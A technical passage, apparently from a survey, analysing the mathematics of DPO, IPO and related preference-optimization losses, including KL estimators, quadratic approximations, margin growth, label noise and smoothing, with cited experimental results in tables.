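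Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an estimator computed from single responses can have the right expected value but the wrong expected gradient. The log-ratio L of an on-policy response is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient, g, averages to zero, so using it as a loss adds only noise. A popular variant with lower variance, L + 1/w − 1, is also unbiased in value, but its gradient averages to that of KL(π_ref, π_θ), with the arguments reversed. The squared estimator ½L² is biased in value (0.172 instead of 0.193 in the two-response example), but its gradient, Lg, averages to the correct KL gradient.

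The penalties ½L² and ¼ρ² therefore have the same expected gradient on-policy. They differ in noise. The gradient of ¼ρ² can be written as

½[(L_1 − L_2)g_1 + (L_2 − L_1)g_2],

in which each response's log-ratio appears relative to that of the other response. Tang and Munos describe this subtraction as a leave-one-out baseline, a standard way of reducing variance without changing the average. In their small-scale experiments it reduced the variance only marginally.

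They also point out that many implementations compute a separate penalty for each token and so miss the influence of early tokens on later ones. The margin in DPO avoids this problem because it adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens before the loss squares it, so the identity holds for whole responses.

All of this requires responses sampled from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the gradient of the squared estimator is unbiased on-policy and notes that it becomes biased when an older version of the policy generated the responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for every way of applying the KL penalty that it compares. Off-policy, ½L² and ¼ρ² are also no longer interchangeable, because only ½L² penalizes a shift shared by all log-ratios.

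### Recovering the RLHF objective

These relations make it possible to translate the expanded DPO loss into the terms of RLHF. The expansion is

E[log(1 + exp(−βρ))] ≈ log 2 − (β/2)E[ρ] + (β²/8)E[ρ²].

Suppose the pairs are independent draws from π_ref and the policy is still close to it. Then E[ρ²] ≈ 4KL(π_θ, π_ref), and the loss becomes

log 2 − (β/2)(E[ρ] − β KL(π_θ, π_ref)).

The bracket looks like the RLHF objective, but with the average margin in place of the expected reward. Converting one into the other takes three steps.

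1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers y_1 with probability σ(r_1 − r_2), in which case the margin is L_1 − L_2. Otherwise it is L_2 − L_1. Averaging over the rater's choice gives E[ρ] = E[(2σ(r_1 − r_2) − 1)(L_1 − L_2)].
2. For weak preferences, 2σ(t) − 1 ≈ t/2. Hence E[ρ] ≈ ½E[(r_1 − r_2)(L_1 − L_2)], which is the covariance of reward and log-ratio under π_ref.
3. Moving from π_ref to π_θ changes the expected reward by E_{π_ref}[(w − 1)r]. Because w averages to 1, this is the covariance of w and r, which is approximately that of L and r near the reference.

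The average margin is therefore approximately the gain in expected reward, and

DPO loss ≈ constant − (β/2)(E_{π_θ}[r] − β KL(π_θ, π_ref)).

Minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the RLHF objective with the same β. This also independently checks the coefficient ¼ in ¼ρ². If it were ½, the KL coefficient would be β/2, and the optimal margin would be twice the reward difference divided by β. By the exact identity behind DPO, the optimal margin is the reward difference divided by β, without the factor of two.

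The optimal margin is small only if the reward difference is small compared with β. For β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.05, which means raters prefer the better response 51.2% of the time. For β = 1, the same margin means they prefer it 62% of the time. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) expands the RLHF objective instead, taking the expected reward to first order and the KL penalty to second order in the model's parameters. There too, a large enough β makes the approximation error as small as desired, because it keeps the policy close to its starting point.

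For other losses with curvature ratio κ, the same calculation gives a KL coefficient of 2κβ, which is β for DPO and 2β for the squared loss. The Bradley–Terry model is not strictly necessary either. Let P(y) be the probability that a response beats a random draw from π_ref. Whatever the raters' preferences, E[ρ] is exactly four times the covariance of P and L. The expanded loss then corresponds to maximizing

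E_{π_θ}[P] − (κβ/2) KL(π_θ, π_ref).

For IPO, κ = 1 and β = 2τ, so the coefficient is τ, as in the objective from which Azar and colleagues derived their loss.

On-policy pairs relax the conditions considerably. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) expands the loss of online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy throughout training, and finds a gradient proportional to that of the RLHF objective, again with the same β. The reason is that the gradient identity already takes care of the quadratic term at any distance from the reference. In the linear term, the gradient of the average margin for weak preferences is

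½E[(r_1 − r_2)(g_1 − g_2)] = E[r g] = ∇E_{π_θ}[r],

which also needs no closeness to π_ref. The only remaining approximations are that the scaled margins and the reward differences are small. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.5, the optimal margin is 5. That is too large for the near-reference argument but unproblematic here, because both the scaled margin and the reward difference are only 0.5.

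### Online IPO as self-play

The on-policy result for IPO is exact because the squared loss has no terms above second order. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies online IPO, in which the current policy generates both responses and a trained preference model labels them. The gradient does not pass through the sampling.

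The gradient of (ρ − 1/(2τ))² is 2ρ∇ρ − (1/τ)∇ρ. By the identity above, its first part averages to 4∇KL. Now let P_θ(y) be the probability that y beats another response from the current policy. Averaging ∇ρ over the labels gives 4E[P_θ g], and the expected gradient of the whole loss is

−(4/τ)(E_{π_θ}[P_θ g] − τ∇KL(π_θ, π_ref)).

The bracket is the update direction of self-play in a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy, and its payoff is the probability that its response beats the opponent's, minus τ times its own KL divergence from π_ref, plus τ times the opponent's. In self-play, a policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself while treating the copy as fixed. Calandriello and colleagues call the two expected updates identical, but they are equal only up to a positive factor, which just rescales the learning rate. Their proof gives 2/τ instead of 4/τ because it counts each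 pair in only one of its two label orders.

The game matters because P_θ changes with the policy. Offline IPO measures every response against the fixed distribution μ, whereas online IPO measures it against an opponent that improves at the same pace. The process comes to rest where

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P_π(y)/τ),

with the same policy on both sides. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, at which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

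Online DPO does not have this property in general. With only two possible responses, its resting point coincides with the equilibrium only if raters are evenly split. But if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF solution is a resting point of online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues also compared the methods on article summarization, using a 770-million-parameter model and PaLM 2 as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from online IPO to those from online DPO in 60.8% of cases, and to those from a KL-regularized policy-gradient method in 79.1%. These results are encouraging for online IPO, but they do not test the gradient identity, which is a mathematical fact, or isolate the game as the cause of the advantage.

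### When only the rejected response is on-policy

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, consider an intermediate case. The preferred responses come from a fixed source π*, such as human writers or a stronger model, and the current policy generates the rejected ones. Their Theorem 4.5 states that for small β the DPO gradient is approximately

(β/2)∇(−E_{π*}[log π_θ(y)] + (β/2)KL(π_θ, π_ref)).

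The first term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains the model to reproduce the preferred responses. DPO would then amount to SFT with a KL penalty.

The proof expands the logistic function in the DPO gradient to first order. The rejected response drops out of the leading term, since E[g] = 0 on-policy, and this leaves −(β/2)E_{π*}[g]. The next order is (β²/4)E[(L_w − L_l)(g_w − g_l)], where the subscripts mark the preferred and the rejected response. Its L_l g_l part averages to ∇KL. Unlike in the fully on-policy case, another part survives, because g_w does not average to zero:

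(β²/4)E_{π*}[(L_w − KL(π_θ, π_ref)) g_w].

Pan and colleagues absorb this part into a correction ε_β to the coefficient of the SFT term and then neglect it for small β. But the correction carries the same factor of β²/4 as the KL term, so a small β cannot justify dropping one and keeping the other. They add that the correction is probably positive, which would only strengthen the SFT term. That would require the rejected responses to have higher log-ratios than the preferred ones, but training raises the log-ratios of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The correction should therefore be negative on average early in training. It reduces the weight of preferred responses that have already become much likelier, adding a second restraint besides the KL penalty. To leading order, DPO in this setting still starts out as SFT.

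To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through SFT. They compared further SFT on the best available responses with online DPO that used the same responses as preferred. The prompts came from the public datasets Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) and UltraFeedback (41,633). The scores are averages over three runs. The last row shows ordinary offline DPO with the same preferred responses and the worst available responses as rejected.

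| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
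| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback, offline DPO | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

SFT and online DPO scored within 1.8 points of each other in all ten comparisons. On UltraFeedback, online DPO was closer to SFT than to offline DPO on four of the five benchmarks, so the similarity is not just due to using the same preferred responses. But online DPO was slightly ahead of SFT in nine of the ten comparisons, and one cannot tell from benchmark scores whether a KL penalty of the predicted strength was at work. The experiment therefore supports the SFT part of the theorem much more than the KL part.

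### Small scaled margins and small margins

The argument that DPO near the reference maximizes the RLHF objective uses two approximations. Replacing the loss with a parabola requires only that the scaled margin βρ be small, but replacing the KL divergence with a quarter of the average squared margin generally requires the margin ρ itself to be small. At the values of β common in practice, ρ stops being small long before βρ does.

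Suppose responses A and B are equally likely under π_ref, β = 0.1, and training favors A over B by a growing margin. The loss columns are for a pair in which the rater preferred A.

| Margin ρ | Scaled margin u | DPO loss | Its quadratic approximation | KL(π_θ, π_ref) | Its quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
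| 2 | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.653 | 3.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.318 | 0.693 | 12.5 |

At a margin of 10, the parabola is within 2% of the true loss, but the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is 18 times too large. The squared margin grows without limit, while the true divergence cannot exceed log 2 ≈ 0.693, its value when the policy always answers A. At a margin of 10, the true divergence has almost stopped growing, and its quadratic estimate rises more than 5,000 times as fast.

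The KL estimate can also be accurate when the quadratic approximation to the loss is not. With β = 10 and a margin of 0.2, the estimate is accurate to within 1%, but the scaled margin of 2 is too large for the quadratic approximation to hold.

A small margin is sufficient for the KL approximation but not necessary. If the log-ratio is normally distributed under π_ref, the KL divergence equals exactly half its variance, however large the variance. This could be relevant for long responses because their log-ratios are sums over many tokens. But the distribution would have to be normal far into its tail. For a typical (root-mean-square) margin of 10, the responses that contribute most to the KL divergence lie about seven standard deviations above the mean log-ratio under π_ref. Samples from π_ref would almost never include these responses, so the data could not confirm the assumption.

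When margins are too large for the KL approximation, the expanded DPO loss can still have the right minimum. For weak preferences it equals, up to a constant,

⅛E[((r_1 − r_2) − β(L_1 − L_2))²].

This is smallest when every reward difference equals β times the difference in log-ratios, which is exactly the RLHF solution, even when the margins are large. In the two-response example, the quadratic estimate overestimates the slope of the KL penalty, but the linear term overestimates the slope of the expected reward by the same factor, so the errors cancel at the optimum but not elsewhere. A policy whose training stops before the optimum has minimized neither objective, and its average squared margin can be a poor guide to its KL divergence even when the parabola fits its loss almost perfectly.

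## Large margins and certain preferences

The quadratic approximation to the DPO loss is accurate up to scaled margins of about 1, but training often goes much further. The quadratic term has an exact counterpart that applies at every margin and also pulls the policy back towards the reference. However, its pull levels off instead of growing indefinitely, and it never quite outweighs the linear term for a pair on which raters always agree. DPO therefore has no finite target margin for such a pair, whatever the value of β.

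### The exact regularizer

Moving the constant log 2 into the last term of the earlier identity gives

log(1 + exp(−u)) = −u/2 + log(2 cosh(u/2)).

The first part is the linear term of the expansion, which pushes the margin up with a constant slope of 1/2. The second part is DPO's regularizer, which pushes it back toward zero with slope ½tanh(u/2). The quadratic approximation replaces this slope with u/4.

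| u | Push up | Exact pull back | Quadratic pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4997 | 2.000 |

At u = 2, where the parabola has its minimum, the exact pull is only 76% of the push. This ratio approaches 100% as u grows but never reaches it.

The same split appears in Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, for the average loss over all pairs. Their first term raises or lowers the log-probability of each response according to how far its win rate against random draws from μ lies above or below 50%. Their second term is half the average of

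KL(B(1/2), B(σ(u))),

where B(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q. Here σ(u) is the probability that y_1 beats y_2 according to the policy's implicit rewards, so the term measures how far the policy has moved from indifference between the two. Written out, the divergence is −½ log(4σ(u)σ(−u)), and because σ(u)σ(−u) = 1/(4 cosh²(u/2)), it equals log cosh(u/2). The factor of one half is there because their version of the loss is half the usual one. DPO's regularizer is thus itself a KL divergence, but between two coins rather than between two policies.

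The rater's choice affects only the linear part, so flipping a label changes the total slope by exactly 1 at every margin. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this fact to defend against an attacker who flips labels. It studies log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from the normalizing constant. For these policies, a flip shifts the pair's gradient by a fixed vector, so a developer can calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, and remove or downweight the most dangerous pairs.

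### The optimal margin when raters disagree

Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability p, and let u be the scaled margin of A over B. The average loss is

−(2p − 1)u/2 + log(2 cosh(u/2)).

The derivative is zero where tanh(u/2) = 2p − 1, which gives

u = log(p/(1 − p)).

The quadratic model's optimum, derived earlier, is 2(2p − 1), which is the first term of the exact optimum's expansion in powers of 2p − 1.

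| p | Exact optimum | Quadratic prediction | Exact margin at β = 0.1 | Curvature at the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.240 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 0.188 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 1.6 | 22.0 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 1.96 | 46.0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | infinite | 2 | infinite | 0 |

The quadratic model's predicted margin is off by less than 10% when up to about 75% of raters agree. At 99% agreement it is less than half the true margin, and for unanimous raters it is finite although the true margin is infinite.

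Under DPO, going from 90% to 99% agreement adds 2.4 to the optimal scaled margin, more than the 2.2 added by going from 50% to 90%. Azar and colleagues consider this potentially undesirable, because small gains near certainty then count as much as far larger gains near an even split. The squared loss does not have this property, because its optimum, 2p − 1, is linear in the agreement rate p.

The last column gives the curvature at the optimum, p(1 − p), which measures how strongly the loss resists small changes in the margin. At 99% agreement, the curvature is about a twenty-fifth of its value at zero margin, so errors in estimating p shift the optimal margin much more. If the data suggest 98% instead of 99%, the optimal scaled margin drops by 0.70, whereas an error of one percentage point near an even split moves it by only 0.04. The vanishing curvature is also a problem for Yang and colleagues,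 whose stability guarantee needs a positive lower bound on it. They obtain one by assuming that training stays within a bounded region around the reference, and they add an explicit quadratic penalty on the parameters in case that bound is too small to be useful.

### The KL penalty at large margins

With only two possible responses, one can compare these forces directly with those in RLHF. Let a be the trained policy's probability of A, d the margin of A over B, and g the reward gap. The slope of the RLHF objective with respect to d is

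a(1 − a)(g − βd).

The restoring force of the KL penalty is therefore βd·a(1 − a). If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, this force peaks at d ≈ 1.5 and is about 500 times weaker at d = 10.

This fading does not affect the optimum, because the reward's pull carries the same factor a(1 − a). The ratio of the penalty to the reward's pull is βd/g, which reaches 1 at d = g/β and keeps growing without limit. In DPO with unanimous raters, the corresponding ratio is tanh(βd/2), which never reaches 1.

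The KL penalty can also fail when preferences are certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unanimous raters imply an infinite reward gap, which no finite β can balance. RLHF has a finite optimum only if the gap in its reward model is finite.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) gives a simpler law for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the margin changes at a rate proportional to g − βd, without the factor a(1 − a). This law is correct for natural gradient ascent, which rescales each update by how strongly it changes the policy, but ordinary gradient ascent slows down as the policy becomes more certain. Both methods converge to the same margin.

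### Gradients that fade and gradients that stop

Tang and colleagues divide their six losses into two groups by their slope at large positive margins. For the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the slope stays negative and shrinks towards zero, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. For the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, the slope becomes exactly zero at u = 1. The squared loss also belongs to the second group, but its slope turns positive and pushes the margin back down.

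| Loss | Slope at u = 0 | Slope at u = 2 | Slope at u = 4 | Best u at p = 0.75 | Best u at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −0.5 | −0.119 | −0.018 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Exponential | −1 | −0.135 | −0.018 | 0.55 | infinite |
| Savage | −0.25 | −0.025 | −0.0006 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | anything from 1 up |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | anything from 1 up |
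| Squared (IPO) | −2 | +2 | +6 | 0.5 | 1 |

Unusually, the hinge loss has the same best margin, 1, for every p between 50% and 100%. This keeps margins from growing without limit, but it also gives a 51% preference the same best margin as a 99% preference.

The curvature ratio κ at zero margin does not determine which group a loss belongs to. The exponential and squared losses both have κ = 1, but only the squared loss has a finite optimum for a unanimous pair.

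Does a fading gradient count as regularization? Tang and colleagues think so, since it slows the policy down, although they regard the other group as more strongly regularized. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* takes the opposite view of β in DPO: *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) argues that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but not where it ends up. The two descriptions are compatible, and how much the slowdown helps depends on how long training lasts. For a single pair under plain gradient descent with very small steps, Xu and colleagues derive

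exp(u) + u = 1 + β²t,

where t is training time in suitable units and u starts at zero. Reaching u = 8 takes about 52 times as long as reaching u = 4. Adam weakens this brake by rescaling the gradients. Xu and colleagues show that, for a single pair, such rescaling changes the speed but not whether the margin has a finite resting point.

### Three responses and three labels

A small example from Azar and colleagues shows the difference. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The dataset contains three labels: y_1 beats y_2, y_2 beats y_3, and y_1 beats y_3. Here β = 1.

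Under the squared loss, all three pairs have a target margin of 1, but they cannot all reach it, because the margin of y_1 over y_3 is the sum of the other two. By symmetry, those two are equal. Calling their common value m, the total loss is

2(m − 1)² + (2m − 1)²,

which is smallest at m = 2/3. The probabilities are then in the ratio exp(4/3) : exp(2/3) : 1. The quadratic model of DPO has κ = 1/2 and hence twice the target margin, so m = 4/3. Under DPO itself, raising both margins always lowers the loss, and m has no finite optimum.

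| Loss | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared (IPO) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Hinge, truncated quadratic | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic model of DPO | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| DPO | tends to 1 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |

The second row shows where small gradient steps from the reference converge, at m = 1. The policy moves further than under the squared loss because the truncated quadratic does not penalize the margin of y_1 over y_3 for overshooting.

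Azar and colleagues trained policies of this kind, each with three adjustable numbers, for 18,000 Adam steps. DPO converged to always choosing y_1 at every regularization strength they tried, whereas IPO stayed closer to the reference as the strength increased. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment at β = 1 with all six losses. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses led to the deterministic policy, and the other three did not.

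DPO can have a finite optimum even when every label is certain. If the third label is reversed, so that y_3 beats y_1, the three labels form a cycle. The margins around a cycle add up to zero, so a convex loss is smallest when all of them are zero, and DPO stays at the reference policy. In general, DPO lacks a finite optimum only if some change to the policy can keep raising at least one margin without lowering any other. The corresponding condition in classification is that the two classes are separable, in which case logistic regression has no finite solution either. Tang and colleagues draw this parallel.

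### The overfitting argument

Azar and colleagues developed IPO to address this problem. They argue that when one response in a pair always wins, the implied reward gap is infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, however large the KL coefficient. The regularization therefore weakens as preferences approach certainty. IPO keeps the reward bounded by using the win probability itself as the reward. With two equally likely responses and a certain preference, IPO's optimal probability for the winner is σ(1/β), or 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 10. This advantage shrinks at the small values of β common in practice. At β = 0.1 the probability is 0.99995, close to DPO's 1.

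Tang and colleagues reply that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so losses with a fading gradient behave reasonably well in practice. Azar and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Training depends on the preferences in the sample, which can be unanimous even when those in the population are not. If 80% of raters prefer A, three independent raters will still agree 52% of the time, and a sample with only one rater is always unanimous. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* predicts that DPO will degenerate in this way on typical preference datasets unless developers add regularization beyond β.

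Which side is right depends on how flexibly the model can fit the labels. If the model can adjust the margin of each pair separately, it can satisfy every label at once, and a pair labelled only once then looks certain. If pairs share features that the model cannot separate, noisy labels on similar pairs contradict each other, as in the cycle above, and the margins remain finite. Large language models have enough parameters to memorize most preference datasets, which supports Azar and colleagues' position when training is long. A short training run may end before the model starts to memorize.

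Azar and colleagues argue that DPO drives the probability of a response that never wins to zero. They argue that this is more common in real data, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of responses contains many of them only once. The dataset printed for their demonstration contains only two responses, each of which beats the other once. Training on it would leave both DPO and IPO at the reference policy, so it cannot be the dataset they used.

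Their last example has four responses. One beats each of its rivals 75% of the time, and another beats one rival 99% of the time but wins only 25% of its other comparisons. They report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks the first and DPO the second, and they attribute DPO's choice to the near-certain preference. The DPO loss does not explain this choice. Setting its derivative to zero shows that, at the optimum, the average of σ(u) over a response's opponents equals its average win rate. If all pairs are equally common and the reference is uniform, DPO therefore ranks responses by average win rate, as IPO does, and puts the first response at the top. DPO's reported choice must be due to uneven sampling or to the optimization.

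Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF may suffer less than DPO when preferences are certain, even though both have the same optimum in theory. Developers regularize RLHF's reward model, so it underfits and assigns a finite reward gap where the labels imply an infinite one. Because the gap is finite, the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though developers can still stop training early.

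Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out a drawback of IPO's remedy, which gives every pair the same target margin. When IPO's τ equals DPO's β, the target is the margin that DPO would assign to a 62% preference, so it is too large for weaker preferences and too small for stronger ones. This criticism applies if the model fits each label separately. If the model instead averages over the labels of repeated or similar comparisons, IPO's optimal margin is (2p − 1)/(2τ), where p is the preference probability, so the margin reflects the strength of the preference.

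Rho's alternative first trains a reward model, then uses its estimated margins to weight each pair's DPO loss. If a pair has a single label, a positive weight changes only how fast the margin grows, so the method does not create a finite optimum for that pair.

### Margins in training runs

Xu and colleagues measured how margins change as language models train. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed. The data were 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with verified correct solutions as the preferred responses and incorrect solutions as the rejected ones. They set β = 0.1 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO, which gives IPO a target margin of 5. After 2,000 steps the DPO margin was 1,540, while the IPO margin oscillated around 5.

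They repeated the comparison on larger and smaller datasets, with the original labels and with 10% of the labels flipped. The last row gives the theoretical resting points for a single isolated pair.

| Dataset | DPO | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (11,600 examples) | 465 | 44 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (7,000) | 257 | 41 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP, programming (374) | 160 | 46 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
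| AIME 2024, harder competition problems (30) | 15 | 8.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Theory | infinite | 22 | 5 | 4 |

In six further models from five families, DPO margins ranged from 204 to 629 and IPO margins from 0.5 to 7.2, so the contrast between large and small margins is robust. The more specific prediction that IPO margins settle at 1/(2τ) was less accurate. On the full MATH dataset, the IPO margin was 0.4 instead of the predicted 5, and when Xu and colleagues varied τ on clean data, the measured margins differed from the predicted ones by 33% on average.

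A margin of 1,540 at β = 0.1 means u = 154, whereas the quadratic model of DPO would have stopped at u = 2. No sequence was longer than 512 tokens, so the log-probabilities must have changed by at least 1.5 per token on average. At u = 154 the slope of the logistic loss is about 10⁻⁶⁷, so the pair's own loss cannot keep its margin growing. The growth probably comes from updates for other pairs, which share the same parameters. Xu and colleagues analyse this coupling and find that pairs with small margins dominate the gradient late in training.

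Flipping labels in the 500-problem dataset reduced DPO's margin sharply:

| Share of labels flipped | Measured margin | log((1 − ε)/ε)/β | Prediction with the fitted parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,041 | infinite | infinite |
| 5% | 114 | 29 | 130 |
| 10% | 97 | 22 | 97 |
| 20% | 64 | 14 | 61 |

The third column is the optimum for noisy labels given above, with p = 1 − ε. The measured margins are about four to five times as large. Xu and colleagues therefore replace β in the formula with a fitted value, β_eff = β/4.4, which they estimated from the run without flipped labels. The last column shows that this value works quite well for all three noise levels. But the fitted value depends on the dataset. It is about β/1.9 for the full-size datasets, and they cannot predict it in advance.

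The margins also vary widely between runs. With four random seeds and clean labels, DPO's margin after 1,000 steps was 152, 348, 785 and 2,219, while IPO's stayed between 4.9 and 7.1. Given that spread, the large drop from clean to noisy labels is more convincing than the exact values at 5%, 10% and 20% noise.

These results bear on the dispute about noisy labels. The theory behind the third column treats every pair as if a share ε of its own labels were flipped. But in a fixed dataset, each label is either flipped or not, and a model that memorized all of them would have no finite optimum even with noise. The sharp drop suggests that the labels constrained each other during these runs, as Tang and colleagues would expect. In the 500-problem runs, however, the scaled margins were still between 6 and 11, a range in which the quadratic approximation is useless.

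### Label smoothing as a remedy

Developers can also add the noise to the loss instead of the data. The conservative version of DPO described earlier treats each label as wrong with probability ε. In terms of the exact split, its loss is

−(1 − 2ε)u/2 + log(2 cosh(u/2)),

the same as the average loss for a pair with p = 1 − ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε shows that smoothing is equivalent to keeping the labels as they are and multiplying the regularizer by α = 1/(1 − 2ε). For a unanimous pair, a finite optimum exists whenever α > 1. Plain DPO has α = 1 and so lies exactly on the boundary. Guo and colleagues prove a more general result for their own loss, which applies the regularizer to unlabelled responses as well: an optimum exists once α exceeds some threshold.

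They also trained Pythia-6.9B on individual responses labelled as desired or undesired, after discarding 99% of the desired ones. Their method's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was 5.6%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not fix this, but raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% for the full dataset.

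Xu and colleagues tested label smoothing on preference pairs, with and without a reference policy. SimPO drops the reference policy, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred response to score higher by a fixed margin. TPO-S is their name for SimPO with label smoothing of ε = 0.05. The scores are from IFEval, a test of instruction following, and are averaged over five seeds.

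| Method | Reference policy | Label smoothing | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| Conservative DPO | yes | yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| SimPO | no | no | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| TPO-S | no | yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| IPO | yes | no | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |

Smoothing lowered DPO's score on all three models and raised SimPO's on all three, although SimPO's gain of 0.3 points on the DeepSeek model was within the noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing hurts DPO because the frozen reference already bounds the margins, but this is hard to reconcile with their own finding that DPO's margins grow without bound despite the reference. IPO, which sets a finite target margin, also scored below DPO on every model, so a finite target alone did not produce a better model. In their AIME runs, the correlation between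 margin size and accuracy was only about 0.13.

Xu and colleagues also varied ε in TPO-S on 60,000 pairs. The final margins fell from 1,605 at ε = 0.01 to 341 at ε = 0.2. This is the order the formula predicts, but the margins were 21 to 36 times as large as it implies. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to a smaller β_eff on larger datasets, but in their earlier fits β_eff increased with dataset size, from β/4.4 for 500 problems to β/1.9 at full size.

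TPO-S smooths a loss on average log-probabilities, so at ε = 0.05 the loss is lowest at a difference of about 29 per token, which is enormous. If the reported margins are sums over whole responses, as their size suggests, the runs probably ended long before reaching that difference, which may be a simpler explanation. SimPO's margin without smoothing had passed 500 and was still growing, but three of the five margins with smoothing were larger, so these runs cannot show that smoothing kept the margins finite. The best accuracy at predicting preferences was between 49% and 52% for every ε.

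## Responses the policy would not produce

An offline loss can fail to act like a KL penalty when margins are large, but it can also fail when every margin in the data is small. The squared-margin penalty depends only on the responses in the dataset, which may include none of the responses that the trained policy now produces.

### Movement that leaves every margin at zero

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses a, b and c the probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset compares only a with b. Training then moves the probabilities to 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99. The log-ratios of a and b are both log(0.005/0.45) = −4.50, so the margin is zero and so is the penalty. The log-ratio of c is log 9.9 = 2.29, which gives

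KL(π_θ, π_ref) = 0.99 × 2.29 − 0.01 × 4.50 = 2.22.

This is close to the largest possible value, log 10 = 2.30, which the policy would reach by always answering c. A zero margin means only that the probabilities of the compared responses changed by the same factor, although Tang and colleagues suggest otherwise. Here both responses lost 99% of their probability.

Occasional sampling of c helps only if c is common enough. Suppose the pairs are drawn independently from π_ref, so that the data can link all three responses, and a and b equally split the reference probability not assigned to c. The policy again moves to probabilities of 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 for a, b and c.

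| Reference probability of c | ¼E[ρ²] | KL(π_θ, π_ref) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.08 | 2.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.066 | 6.78 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00017 | 13.62 |

In the first row, the squared margins estimate the divergence well. In the last row, the estimate is 80,000 times too small, and a dataset of 10,000 pairs would have only a 2% chance of containing c. Most texts that a language model could write are far rarer than that.

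Part of the problem comes from taking differences, and fixing that part would not require more data. KL(π_ref, π_θ), the average of −L(y) over samples from the reference policy, is between 3.8 and 4.6 in all three rows because a and b have become much less likely. The margin does not reflect this shared drop, because subtracting one log-ratio from another cancels any change they have in common.

### The mixture-of-Gaussians counterexample

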